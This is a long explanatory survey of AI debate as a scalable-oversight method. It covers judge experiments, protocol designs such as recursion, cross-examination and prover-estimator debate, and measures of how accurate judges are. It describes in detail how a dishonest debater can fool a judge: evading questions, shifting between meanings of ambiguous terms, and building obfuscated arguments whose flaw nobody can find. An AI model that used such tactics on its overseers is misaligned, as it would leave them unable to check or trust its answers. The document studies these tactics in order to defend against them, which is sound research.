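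The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful understanding of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means he could find.

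### How the dishonest side got away with it

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers seemed to be rushing, so the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, they didn't reliably find the right answer.

One reason was that debaters could evade questions. In an ice debate, the honest debater asked whether the level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to know what she meant by varying density, then asking her a question of his own. The judges struggled to remember which questions still needed an answer, and the debaters often just repeated their most persuasive point in new words.

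The dishonest debater could also win by choosing how to break the problem down. Suppose Bob says that once the air escapes, the ice floats lower and more of it is under water. Both statements are true, and together they suggest that the water rises. But they leave out the air pocket, which no longer takes up room below the waterline. Alice can explain this, but she is then arguing about Bob's analysis instead of presenting her own. The researchers thought that honest debaters did worse in this position than when they made the constructive case themselves.

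Ambiguous wording caused trouble too, because a debater could use a phrase in one sense and defend it in another. A judge could also misread the question, as in the debate about P and BPP that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes.

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They also wanted dishonest debaters to feel at a basic disadvantage that better tactics couldn't overcome.

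### Narrowing the debate to one claim

A method called recursion is meant to stop evasion by making the debaters argue about smaller and smaller claims. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four claims, using 250 characters in all. Each side then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other side must either concede or challenge each objection. The next round is only about one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

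For example, Bob says there are nine primes up to 20, and Alice says there are eight. Bob claims that five of his nine are up to 10. Alice objects because only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). Bob challenges her objection, so the next round is about the primes up to 10, and he can no longer change the subject to the primes between 10 and 20. As in the number-adding example, the judge ends up with a question small enough to answer herself.

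Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, because rules that worked even then would be safe. If the choice is instead given to a random side each round, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they get to choose, and the debate may never reach anything the judge understands. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* solves this by making debaters give up a small part of their score in order to choose. A debater who wants another round offers that part of their score. If neither offers, the debate ends, and if both do, one is picked at random to give it up and choose the objection.

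Recursion can't catch a misleading argument made entirely of true claims, like Bob's account of the sinking ice, because Alice has nothing false to object to. Barnes and Christiano therefore add to every round the question of which answer its claims really support. Alice can choose to pursue that question and explain about the air pocket.

Debaters who are unsure need a way to say so, and the scoring should not reward them for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Alice says 98% and Bob says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Bob wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano instead compare the two probabilities with a logarithmic score. Bob gains log₂(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.03 when the claim is true, but loses log₂(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 7.64 when it is false. On average he loses about 0.12 per claim.

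One drawback of recursion is that a debater who has the right answer can lose by supporting it badly, as with the eight numbers. Another is that the judge sees the last claim with little of the argument around it, and a short statement taken out of context is often ambiguous.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Bob's claim about the primes up to 10 is ambiguous in this way. He can reach a total of five by counting three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If Alice challenges the first count, he lists 2, 3 and 5, and if she challenges the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each count is defensible alone, but together they include 5 twice.

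In general, Bob argues that an ambiguous claim X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false. When Alice attacks either step, Bob picks the reading that makes that step correct. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters who have to fit a concept into 250 characters will also be ambiguous.

Asking Bob what he means doesn't help much if he already knows which part Alice is attacking. Barnes and colleagues therefore let Alice question a copy of Bob as he was when he made the statement. With an AI debater, this only requires saving the model's state. In the ice debate, it would work as follows.

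1. Bob writes that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The software saves a copy of him at this point.
2. Alice asks the copy whether "its displacement" means the space that the ice and the air take up below the waterline, or the space that the ice alone takes up.
3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument she will challenge.
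4. If the copy says ice alone, Alice challenges the step from displacement to spilling, since the escaping air frees as much room as the sinking ice takes up. If it says ice and air, she challenges the claim that the displacement increases.
5. If Bob later gives the phrase the other meaning, Alice shows the judge the copy's answer.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to quote. If Bob refused to pick a meaning, Alice could rephrase the question and then quote his evasive replies.

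She may also put the same question to about ten copies of Bob. If Bob answers at random between two meanings, the chance that all ten agree is only 1 in 512. But the rule lets her choose which answer to show, and a dishonest debater can use this against an honest one. If an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time, ten copies will produce at least one bad answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge how many copies gave each answer would be fairer, although it takes up more of the judge's attention.

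Cross-examination also lets debate settle more questions in theory. Recursion works only if a debater can describe the disputed claim in the space available. Suppose Bob makes a false claim about how a computation ends, and the computation's memory is too long to fit in the transcript, so he describes its state at the halfway point only vaguely. Many exact states might fit the first half of the computation, and many others might fit the second, but none fits both, so Alice can't say which half is wrong. If she can question a copy of Bob from the start of the debate, he has in effect committed to every bit of every state, and she can ask for only the bits she needs.

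Cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, though the proof may be exponentially long. The result assumes that the debaters can handle such proofs and that each knows what the other would say. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several physics debates, but they give no accuracy figures. It may make training unstable, because a debater does best by coordinating with his own copies while remaining unpredictable to his opponent.

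Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues instead let a debater who gets an unexpected answer return to the round where the term first appeared and continue from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

They also suggested teams of two. Bob's partner waits outside, sees the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the question for him. Alice's partner then reads both answers, and Alice's team wins if her partner correctly guesses which one came from Bob's partner. They hadn't tested this version. One obvious weakness is that a team expecting to lose could issue a challenge and win half the time by guessing.

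### Questions, quotations and turns

Letting the judge ask questions deals with the misreading in the P and BPP debate, because the debaters can tell from her questions what she has misunderstood. But the dishonest debater may then encourage the misunderstanding. Questions also take up the judge's time, and they did not significantly improve accuracy in the preliminary tests with AI judges mentioned earlier.

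Sometimes the question is unclear. When Barnes and colleagues were inventing dishonest arguments, they found that several promising physics problems had a reasonable case for a different answer. Barnes and Christiano added a person whose only job is to explain what the question means. This person has read similar problems but knows no more physics than the judge, and sees neither the debate nor the official answer. The debaters then have less reason to argue about wording, but the debate needs one more person, whose interpretation might be mistaken.

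Debaters also can't misquote a text when software verifies their quotations. In the OpenAI rules, a debater can label a piece of earlier text "(3)" and refer to it by that label. The judge can trust that the label stands for exactly those words, so Bob can't misquote Alice. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, verified quotations likewise stopped debaters from inventing evidence.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose a story says, "The captain told them the ship was safe. He was lying." A debater can quote only the first sentence, and the opponent can supply the second only if they have room. Verifying quotations also requires a trustworthy text, and a puzzle about melting ice doesn't come with one. Barnes and colleagues had tried debates about texts and moved to physics partly because they wanted the judge to face unfamiliar concepts.

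The order of speaking can also distort a verdict. The first speaker may set the framework, and the last may make a point nobody has time to answer. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, also raised the concern that attacking a case and building one may not be equally easy, a known problem in competitive policy debate. Barnes and colleagues responded by having both sides write at the same time. Each side makes its own case and then attacks the other's, so neither can wait to see the other's framework before choosing one. But the two cases may hardly address each other until the objections begin, so the debate needs more rounds to reach the disagreement.

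If the debaters do take turns, the designer can hold the debate twice, with a different debater speaking first each time. Suppose a judge would have a credence of 0.55 in Alice's answer based on the arguments alone, but adds 0.1 for whoever speaks first. She reports 0.65 when Alice opens and 0.45 when Bob does. The average is 0.55, so Alice wins, whereas Bob would have won a single debate in which he spoke first. Holding two debates doubles the work, and a human judge will remember the first, so the second needs a new judge. With simultaneous turns, the designer can reuse the speeches and swap only the order in which the judge reads them. Neither method corrects a bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a preference for long speeches.

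### When nobody can find the mistake

All these rules help an honest debater who knows where her opponent's mistake is. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false and that it must therefore contain a flaw, but neither can find the flaw.

Formal logic gives a way to build an argument whose mistake is hard to locate. Suppose Bob has to defend a false claim F. He picks another claim, A, that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. Since F is false, the first statement is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Alice doesn't know whether A is true, so she doesn't know which statement to challenge.

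Bob can now split either statement again. To defend any claim P, he picks a new claim Q that is equally uncertain and says:

- (a) if Q is true, then P is true;
- (b) if statement (a) is true, then P is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So when P is true, both (a) and (b) are true. When P is false, exactly one is false, which is (a) if Q is true and (b) if Q is false. Again, Alice can't tell which without knowing whether Q is true.

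Each round of splitting doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements. If Alice has to pick one at random, she has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. If the judge checks 50 of them at random, she has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 90% chance of finding the mistake, she would have to check 922.

Alice can be sure the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake, just as a test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime. The calculation doesn't reveal that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The factors of a small number can be found by trial and error, but RSA-2048, which cryptographers published as a challenge, has 617 digits. A fast test shows that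 it has factors, but no known method can find them in a practical amount of time.

Bob can therefore claim that RSA-2048 is prime and split the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges. He says that neither range contains a factor. Alice knows that this is false for one of the ranges, but if she could always tell which, she could factor the number. Bob then splits whichever range she picks. If she guesses each time, the chance that her range still contains a factor after twenty rounds is about one in a million.

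### Why the judge can't tell who is honest

Now suppose Alice is the one with a long argument, a proof that the fast test works. Bob says he is sure it contains a mistake but can't say where, which is exactly what Alice said about his argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other rejects, because they disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw. Every step the judge checks in Alice's argument is right, but so is almost every step she checks in Bob's.

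Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a debate fail. Alice could explain that a mistake in her proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so Bob's failure to find a mistake counts for more than her failure to find a factor. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could see, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

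They looked for signs that would identify such arguments. An obfuscated argument isn't the reason its author came to believe the conclusion, but the same can be true of an honest expert's argument. She may have found the answer through experience or intuition and then have to build a longer argument that a layperson can follow. Many honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, are also long and fail if any one step fails. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics problems, each had around 30 claims before they had expanded half of it, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. If an argument needs sixty independent claims and each is 99% likely, the chance that all are true is only 55%.

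A reader of *Debate update* suggested that Alice could start a debate about whether Bob's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that Alice's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that Bob's approach makes things messy, but she can't break that feeling down into steps for the judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough that checking steps at random would find a flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many flaws. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, the class of problems the judge can decide shrinks from the complexity classes PSPACE or NEXP to MA. MA contains roughly the problems where a yes answer has a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly, perhaps with the help of random numbers.

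### Writing everything out

One response is to give up recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, the debater who defends an answer writes out the full argument in steps that a human could judge, and the opponent only has to point to a bad step. The method is called doubly efficient because an honest debater can win without doing much more computing than the task itself requires, and the judge needs to examine very little.

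The debater who writes the argument has to do more work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes software. The system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would have to explain only the function its opponent questions.

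*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when the AI's own reasoning is short, the version a human can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce. This gives designers a reason to return to recursion, which brings back the problem of flaws that nobody can find.

### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but changes who has to find a mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for these claims and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong.

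The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The software draws yes or no at random according to Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she gets a small initial reward.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then offers a few smaller claims that are meant to settle the question.
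4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false among these claims. The software draws one combination and works out which answer it implies.
5. Alice gains if that answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues from step 3 with that claim as the question.
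7. In the last round, a human verdict on the claim takes the place of the random draw.

Write *p* for Bob's earlier probability and *m* for the answer that his new probabilities produce, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *s* be +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". With *k* rounds still to come, her reward is

*s* × (*m* − *p*) / *ρ*^*k*,

and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign. The number *ρ* (rho) is normally greater than one, so the stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round. In a debate with *d* rounds before the last, the initial reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), the smallest of all.

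Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. One range does contain a factor, but neither debater knows which. Bob has run the fast test, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0, and Alice gets no initial reward. He then gives each of her ten claims a probability of 0.9, assuming that exactly one is false. This agrees with his first estimate, so she gains nothing from the comparison.

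Alice picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low. If the judge can check that range, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 0.9 is too high. To win, Alice would now have to find the factor, which Bob would have had to do under the old rules.

### Which true arguments survive

The new rules put honest provers at risk, because Bob can now cast a little doubt on many true claims at once. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and depends on ten true claims. Bob denies the conclusion and gives each claim a probability of 0.9, as he did when she was lying. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, so Alice can expose only a small error.

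Whether this works depends on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing the true answers to its smaller claims, so that each is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*, makes its conclusion wrong with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*. This must hold for every *ε*, however the errors are linked.

If all ten claims must be true, *ρ* is 10. Bob can make each claim false 10% of the time, with exactly one false each time, so that the conclusion always fails. The paper contrasts this with a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support it. To remove the majority, Bob has to change the results of 10 of those 40, so each supporting study must be wrong a quarter of the time. That gives a *ρ* of 4, even though there are sixty claims.

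The table shows the payoffs when the judge checks a claim after one breakdown into ten true claims. The designer must choose *ρ* in advance, and Bob either tells the truth or denies the conclusion in the way that loses him the least.

| What the conclusion needs | Designer's *ρ* | Alice's payoff if Bob is honest | Alice's payoff if Bob denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
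| All ten claims | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| More than half of the claims | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the first row, Bob does better by lying, because the argument is more fragile than the designer assumed. In the third row, he has to make five of the ten claims false to overturn the conclusion. Each gets a probability of 0.5, and Alice gains 0.5 when the judge finds that the claim she picked is true. Raising *ρ* to 10 protects the fragile argument but cuts Alice's reward for a right answer to 0.01, which is a weak training signal.

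The signal weakens quickly in longer debates. The number of debates needed to see a useful difference grows roughly as *ρ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 32 debates if *ρ* is 2 and 100,000 if *ρ* is 10. Ordinary recursive debate in which Bob picks one of ten claims at random each time also needs about 100,000.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. If Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is *ρ*-stable, she can expect at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), however much computing Bob has. The other result limits what she can gain by lying. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

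(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who is right 60% of the time can therefore earn little more than 60% of what a fully honest one would. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated, so the worst that instability can do is make the protocol reject a true answer.

The proof of the limit constructs a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't distinguish from the truth. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test available to Alice would reveal an error, he adjusts his probabilities to pass it, and after a limited number of adjustments no such test remains. Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and isn't much more complex than Alice, but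 not that training will find him.

The amount of computing he needs also grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round. With *q* claims, it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten. The ten-claim examples would therefore be hard to run, and a practical debate would need to offer only a few claims at a time.

The guarantee assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then makes the best reply. In training, this means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. If the conditions hold except on a small share *ε* of questions, scaled down by *ρ*^(*d*+1), she answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of all questions correctly at any such equilibrium. If *ε* is 1%, she answers over 95% correctly.

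The researchers say the protocol mitigates obfuscation but doesn't solve it. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step does, so even a correct proof may be too unstable for the protocol. They suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, and saving prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The definition of stability also had to be corrected. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed in the July 2026 revision.

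The paper reports no experiments with language models. Its guarantee is about averages, so the payoff from one debate doesn't show whether that debate's answer is right. The proof also assumes the human verdict in the last round is correct.

### How little the judge has to read

All of these protocols take human time, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, in the question and transcript combined, to decide correctly, and they don't limit how much the debaters write.

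For a million-step computation, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which are Bob's pointer to the disputed step. Doubling the length of the computation therefore adds only one bit. The paper calls this method cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning a copy of a debater.

The judge could instead follow the debaters through the computation from its output back to an input, reading one bit at each layer. If the million steps form 1,000 layers, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits. Having Alice write everything out leaves the judge much less to read, but it makes Alice do the kind of work that recursive debate was supposed to avoid.

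The main theorem concerns debates in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Such debates can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each length of question. The judge can't read many fewer bits than this, because *ℓ* yes-or-no readings let her choose among at most about 2^*ℓ* places to look. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, she needs about 20 readings to be able to reach them all. Letting her choose at random where to look saves at most a few readings.

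Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't establish whether so few readings would be enough for debaters with limited computing power, who can't always find the wrong step. They also leave open whether debates between real language models would show the same pattern.

A judge who has only a few bits to read can still misread them. If she misreads each of the 23 bits independently with a probability of 1%, there is a 21% chance that she gets at least one wrong. If the mistake is in Bob's pointer, she goes to the wrong step, probably finds nothing wrong with it, and sides with Alice. In a debate in ordinary language, the last "bit" might be whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it, which a person can easily get wrong. Unless the protocol is built to tolerate such errors, each error is more likely to decide the debate when the judge reads less.

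## Measuring how often judges get it right

A debate can safely depend on a few bits if the judge rarely misreads anything, so a designer needs to know how often her judges make mistakes. In the basic test, an experimenter picks questions whose answers she knows and the judge doesn't, has debaters argue for a right answer and a wrong one, and counts how often the judge chooses the right one. But the same judge can look good or bad depending on the questions and on what the experimenter compares the debates with.

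### Choosing the questions

Irving and Askell set out the requirements for a fair test in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The experimenter must know the right answer. The wrong answer must be plausible, or the honest debater will win however poor the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge. The complete argument for the right answer should also be too long to fit in the debate. If the honest debater can give a full proof in the first speech, the opponent's replies make no difference and the experimenter learns little about debate.

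The judge also needs some facts she can check. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen. If one says heads and the other says tails, the judge cannot tell from their arguments who is right.

The test should also remove signs of lying that people show and an AI might not. A human liar may sound nervous, avoid eye contact or need longer to think. Irving and Askell suggest showing judges a finished transcript, which hides the pauses but stops judges from asking questions. Michael and colleagues let their judges ask questions, but their software showed neither speech until both debaters had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write.

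These requirements conflict. Photographs of cats and dogs provide many questions whose answers are certain, but judging them is very different from judging a scientific claim. Debates between experts are more realistic, but experts are expensive, and many have no practice at keeping a false story consistent.

Several groups have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Michael and colleagues accepted a question only if most of five readers who had 45 seconds with the story got it wrong and every reader with unlimited time got it right. These results are evidence that the question has a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Judges started with a credence between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, so few of them could guess the answer from the question.

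Even so, the debaters considered some of the official answers arguable or wrong. From their ratings, the researchers estimated that the best possible judge would score about 92.5% instead of 100%.

The experimenter also needs enough sessions. If judges are right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, she needs roughly 250 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Michael and colleagues, who found these accuracy rates, had 154 debates and 96 consultancies.

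### Telling a poor judge from a lenient one

Suppose a lenient judge hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and accepts 90 of the true claims and 60 of the false. She is right 130 times out of 200, or 65% of the time. A balanced judge accepts 70 of the true claims and 30 of the false, so she is right 70% of the time. The two are almost equally good at telling true claims from false ones, and their scores differ mainly because the lenient judge is more willing to accept a claim.

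Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates ability from willingness. It assumes that each claim leaves the judge with an impression of how convincing it is. True claims are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. She accepts a claim if her impression of it is above some threshold. Her ability to discriminate, written *d*′ (d-prime), is the distance between the average true claim and the average false one, measured in standard deviations. If her impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then

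*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims she accepts, *F* is the share of false claims she accepts, and *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28, so the lenient judge has a *d*′ of 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. The judge's bias is

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2,

which is negative if she is lenient, positive if she is strict, and zero if she is equally likely to reject a true claim and accept a false one.

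| | Lenient judge | Balanced judge |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 90% | 70% |
| False claims accepted | 60% | 30% |
| *d*′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| *c* | −0.77 | 0 |
| Accuracy if half of the claims are true | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy if nine in ten are true | 85% | 70% |

The last two rows show why accuracy alone is a bad guide. When most claims are true, the lenient judge is much more accurate than the other, although neither judge has changed. An experimenter who tests judges on equal numbers of true and false claims may therefore choose the wrong judge for a model that is usually right. They may also think a judge has improved when only the proportion of true claims has changed.

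The distinction also affects how the designer should respond to a poor score. The lenient judge needs a different instruction, because she could reach almost 70% on the even mixture just by demanding more before she accepts anything. A balanced judge with a low *d*′ can't improve by moving her threshold, so the designer needs to improve the debates, train her better, or find a better judge.

Calculating *d*′ requires separate results for true and false claims, but many experimenters report only a single accuracy figure. The estimate is also unreliable with small samples, and it can mislead if the judge's impressions of true claims vary much more than her impressions of false ones.

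A judge in a consultancy can be lenient and believe every consultant. In a debate, accepting one answer means rejecting the other, so even a judge who finds every argument convincing has to decide which side's argument is more convincing.

### When the judge lacks information

The earliest tests with people found no benefit from hearing both sides. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the text. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers while looking at the text.

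Some judges saw only the text, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the arguments as well. The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help further, and judges who saw extracts without arguments did best. Lack of time probably wasn't the main reason the arguments didn't help, since the typical judge with arguments answered after 57 seconds. A quarter of the judges who completed a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but they were no more or less accurate than the others.

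The researchers wondered whether the problem was that neither writer had answered the other, so they added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also gave judges five minutes per judgement, let them abstain, and kept only the better half of 32 candidate judges.

Judges who saw only the text and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Judges who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than 75% sure, judges were wrong 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% of the time with them. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

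Michael and colleagues got a better result after changing several things at once. Their judges saw only quotations from the story. The debaters could respond to each other and to the judge for as many rounds as the judge wanted. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and consultancies lasted 4.

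The sample leaves the size of the advantage very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 21 percentage points based on the reported percentages. The researchers also didn't add consultancy until June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. They ran partial checks for these differences, but a new experiment would be more convincing.

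Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, so the amount of evidence judges saw can't explain debate's advantage. The researchers suggest that judges could rely more on what a debater said because an opponent would have attacked it. But they didn't test showing judges quotations without arguments, which worked best in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues.

Michael and colleagues also reported how judges did with honest and dishonest consultants, so *d*′ can be estimated. The 88% in the table is based on the assumption that half of the human consultants were honest.

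| Consultant | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |

Judges were too ready to believe human consultants and too suspicious of GPT-4, a leading model at the time. But leniency explains little of debate's advantage. An unbiased judge with a *d*′ of 1.43 would be right 76% of the time, still well below the 84% in debate. The opposing debater seems mostly to have helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

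With GPT-4 as the debater, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, where it had no opponent, so there was no sign that an opponent helped. GPT-4 was a poor liar, which made a dishonest consultant easy to catch, and it was not very good at catching lies. Judges gave it low ratings for how well it responded to the other side, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

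Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, then got better results with AI debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report that human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment reached 88% accuracy. This suggests that GPT-4's failure a year earlier was due to that debater or its instructions, not to AI debate in general.

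### When the judge lacks skill

All of these debaters had extra information they could show the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks on which the debaters were more capable than the judges but had no extra information. Both the debaters and the judges were language models.

They also had the judge answer some questions directly, without hearing from anyone. This comparison is essential when the judge can see all the evidence, because she may already know the answer. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate didn't consistently beat direct answers when the debaters had no extra information. But debate did beat consultancy.

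Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can make a judge less accurate than she would be alone. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time by herself, 70% after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. An experimenter who tested only debate and consultancy would report a ten-point advantage for debate, although the judge was no more accurate with debate than alone.

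The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the results are more useful as a warning about baselines than as a measure of current debaters' ability. More recent experiments have found gains without an information gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found gains when the critic could assess answers better than the judge and the judge tested the critic's claims. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, human judges were more accurate after the debate than before it.

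### When the judge already has an opinion

People judging debates about an unfamiliar story start with no view, but on questions that matter to them they usually have one, and it may be wrong. Rahman and colleagues studied this situation using 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. Each judge gave an answer, heard a debate or a consultancy from GPT-4o, and answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and both debaters and consultants could cite reference sources.

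The researchers chose the claims by having GPT-4o screen candidates against six criteria, mostly adapted from Irving and Askell's, and then checking the results by hand. For example, they wanted the false version of each claim to be plausible and the wording not to give the answer away.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Mainstream judges finished at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. The paper's summary describes this difference of 15.2 percentage points as an improvement, but debate itself improved their answers by 6.9 points, and most of the rest of the gap arose because consultancy made their answers worse. For sceptical judges, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, which could easily be chance.

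According to the combined published figures for honest and dishonest consultants, judges ended up agreeing with about 84% of the true answers that consultants defended and 63% of the false ones. That gives a *d*′ of only 0.67 and a *c* of −0.66, so these judges were lenient and poor at telling true answers from false ones. An unbiased judge with the same *d*′ would be right 63% of the time, so leniency again explains only a small part of debate's advantage.

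The most worrying result comes from the 76 sessions in which mainstream judges started with the right answer and a single consultant argued against it. The judges switched to the wrong answer in about 60% of these sessions.

Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. They then told it to answer as a particular participant, giving it that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. The debaters were told about the person too, and the judge's accuracy rose to 78.5%. But GPT-4o was judging debates between copies of itself, so this didn't test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model.

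A debater's own beliefs may also matter. In most experiments, the experimenter counts whichever debater defends the wrong answer as dishonest. But a model that believes the wrong answer can defend it sincerely, and may do so as well as an honest opponent. In that case nobody is lying, so the experiment can't test whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

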